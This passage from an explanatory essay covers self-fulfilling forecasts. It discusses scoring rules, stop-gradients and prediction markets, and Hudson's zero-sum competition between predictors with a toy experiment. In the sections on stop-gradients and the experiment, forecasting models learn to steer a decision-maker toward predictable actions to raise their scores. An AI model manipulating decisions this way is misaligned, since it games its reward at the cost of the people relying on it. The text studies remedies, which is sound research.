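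One solution, which Boeken and colleagues describe, is to reward the predictor according to how well things turn out for the decision-maker, and to add a suitably scaled proper score to encourage accurate probabilities. A hospital, for example, could penalize the predictor for each death. This requires the decision-maker to put a number on every outcome, which is easier for a single patient's survival than for most public decisions. In an earlier proposal, which Hudson cites, the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random among all the actions, so that every forecast has a chance of being tested. A hospital could not reasonably choose treatments this way if it expected some of them to kill patients.

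### Ignoring the forecast's own influence

A predictor could also treat the courier's probability as fixed when choosing each forecast, despite knowing that the forecast affects it. The predictor starts with some forecast, works out her probability in response, adopts that as the new forecast, and repeats. With f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q and a starting forecast of 1, the next forecasts are 0.8, 0.7, 0.65 and so on, approaching the honest forecast of 0.6.

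In *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, Treutlein and Hudson study this approach for AI systems that make forecasts. A *stop-gradient* is an instruction in a training program to ignore one route by which a change in the forecast would affect the score. Here the program ignores the forecast's effect on the outcome and only adjusts the forecast to match the outcome. If training settles on a forecast, that forecast is self-confirming.

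Which forecast the process settles on depends on where it starts. With the bank-run response function, the counting forecast of 0.58 drifts down to 0.1, while a starting forecast of 0.62 drifts up to 0.9. A small accidental difference in the starting point has determined where the courier will drive, even though the predictor did not choose between the two outcomes to get a better score. The process may also fail to settle, as it does with the smoothly contrary courier when the predictor replaces each forecast with the courier's full response to it.

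Treutlein and Hudson warn that other parts of a training procedure can undo the safeguard. If developers try several learning methods and keep the one with the best total score, they will favour any method that makes outcomes more predictable. Similarly, a program that tries different announcements, records the average score of each, and repeats the highest-scoring one will end up repeating announcements that make outcomes more predictable.

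Prediction markets can achieve much the same result by dividing influence over the outcome among many traders. If the market announces the average of their forecasts, each trader barely affects the outcome and does best by being accurate. For the courier with f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q, 100 traders of equal weight, each graded by the Brier score, would settle at about 0.601, while a single trader would forecast 1. The protection disappears if a few traders dominate the market or act together.

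### Making predictors compete

Hudson's remedy is to ask two or more predictors and grade each one by its own score minus the average score of the others. These grades always sum to zero, so a predictor gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable if that raises every predictor's score equally.

Suppose two predictors advise the hospital, which judges each treatment by the more hopeful of their two forecasts. If one predictor claims a 95 percent risk with extra care and the other honestly reports 20 percent, the hospital gives the care. The liar's expected Brier score is then 0.72, much worse than the honest predictor's 0.16. If both lie, either can gain by switching to the truth about extra care, because the hospital then chooses it and the other predictor is scored on its false forecast. Hudson proves that with this kind of zero-sum grading and this decision rule, the decision-maker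 takes the best action in every equilibrium. No symmetric scoring rule outside the zero-sum family can guarantee this. The decision-maker can also search many options by repeatedly halving the list, so 1,024 options need only ten comparisons.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the same true probabilities. A rival that always forecasts 50 percent has a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Subtracting that constant from a better-informed predictor's score doesn't change its incentives, so it again has a reason to steer the hospital towards the predictable option.

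#### The toy experiment

Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers describing the context. A randomly generated neural network supplied the true probabilities. A simulated decision-maker with random preferences chose with some randomness, favouring actions with better forecasts. Hudson deliberately gave the forecasting models an incentive to manipulate the decision by training them in a way that let them learn how their forecasts affected it.

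Models with no safeguard became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took, because they learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving early. With zero-sum grading, both kinds of accuracy rose and the decision-maker did better. Results were similar whether a model competed against a frozen copy of itself or against a slightly different forecast, which Hudson produced by randomly switching off parts of the same network.

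In another test, zero-sum training reduced manipulation that a model had already learned. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked better than removing the incentive to manipulate. It also appeared to work better than competition against an exact copy, but that difference was not statistically significant. The results held with the Brier score and with more than two predictors. They show that the method can work when the competing predictors have nearly the same information, which is the case the theorem covers. They don't show how well it would work when the predictors' information differs.

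#### Competition over an announced forecast

Hudson's proof concerns forecasts that are conditional on an action, but the courier's case shows that competition can also discourage exaggeration in a plain announcement. Suppose she hears the average q of two forecasts and takes the bridge with probability f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q. If both predictors say 0.6, they tie. If one says 1 instead, the average is 0.8 and she takes the bridge with probability 0.7. The exaggerator is off by 0.3 and the rival by only 0.1, so the exaggerator loses by 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08 in squared error.

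Competition between predictors is less reliable with the bank-run response function. If both predictors say 0.9, one of them can switch to 0, which lowers the average forecast to 0.45 and her probability of taking the bridge to 0.41. Since 0 is closer to 0.41 than 0.9 is, the predictor who switched wins. Zero-sum grading removes the reward for making her predictable, but a predictor can still win by changing her behavior so that the rival's forecast is wrong.

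### Who should choose between correct forecasts

When forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would both come true, the people involved may want different ones. Suppose the forecast is the probability that the courier takes the bridge, and the tunnel takes her 20 minutes longer. A forecast of 0.9 then saves her an average of 16 minutes a morning compared with 0.1. Her colleague loses 30 by missing her at the tunnel and 10 by missing her at the bridge. With either forecast, the colleague does best to wait at the more likely exit, and will do so. The colleague prefers the forecast of 0.1, because the average loss is 1 after that forecast and 3 after a forecast of 0.9.

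If only the predictor knows that there is a choice, it should disclose the choice, because knowing about it doesn't give the predictor the right to make it. King and Mertens explain why undisclosed choices are hard to challenge. When a forecast turns out false, people learn that something has gone wrong, but a self-fulfilling forecast comes true and hides the mistake. In their example, a software fault makes a police department's forecasts of high-crime areas random. One captain sends extra officers to the forecast areas, where they record more crime, so the forecasts look sound. Another changes which officers patrol those areas but doesn't add any, and soon notices that the forecasts are no good.

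Responsibility is also easy to evade, because the predictor can claim only to have forecast the outcome, and the person who used the forecast can claim only to have prepared for it. King and Mertens trace this to a "process mistake", in which people treat something they influence as outside their control. A colleague who asks for "the" probability of the bridge makes this mistake when either of two probabilities would be correct.

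The colleague has a fair claim to know both forecasts and what each would cost, but paying for a forecast does not by itself entitle anyone to choose another person's route. The courier has the strongest claim to choose the route, because she does the driving and loses the time. If her choice costs the colleague a lot, they can bargain openly, as they would over any other disagreement about work.

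Telling the courier about both forecasts may change her response, since f described what she does after hearing one number. The predictor may then have to start learning her behaviour again, but that is not a good reason to keep her ignorant. King and Mertens argue that a "prediction" is no longer really a prediction once everyone knows it is meant to bring about its own outcome. The courier would then be making a decision, which the predictor could go back to forecasting.

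Some agents cannot choose for themselves which forecast comes true. King and Mertens discuss doctors who predict a poor outcome for a patient in a coma and then withdraw life support, which makes the prediction come true. The doctors may understand this and be acting in the patient's interests, but the death does not show that the patient would have fared badly on life support. In a bank run, each depositor can choose only for themselves, even if nearly all of them would prefer the forecast that keeps the bank open. Somebody else has to decide what to announce, and they should justify it by its consequences for the depositors, since the other forecast would have been just as accurate.
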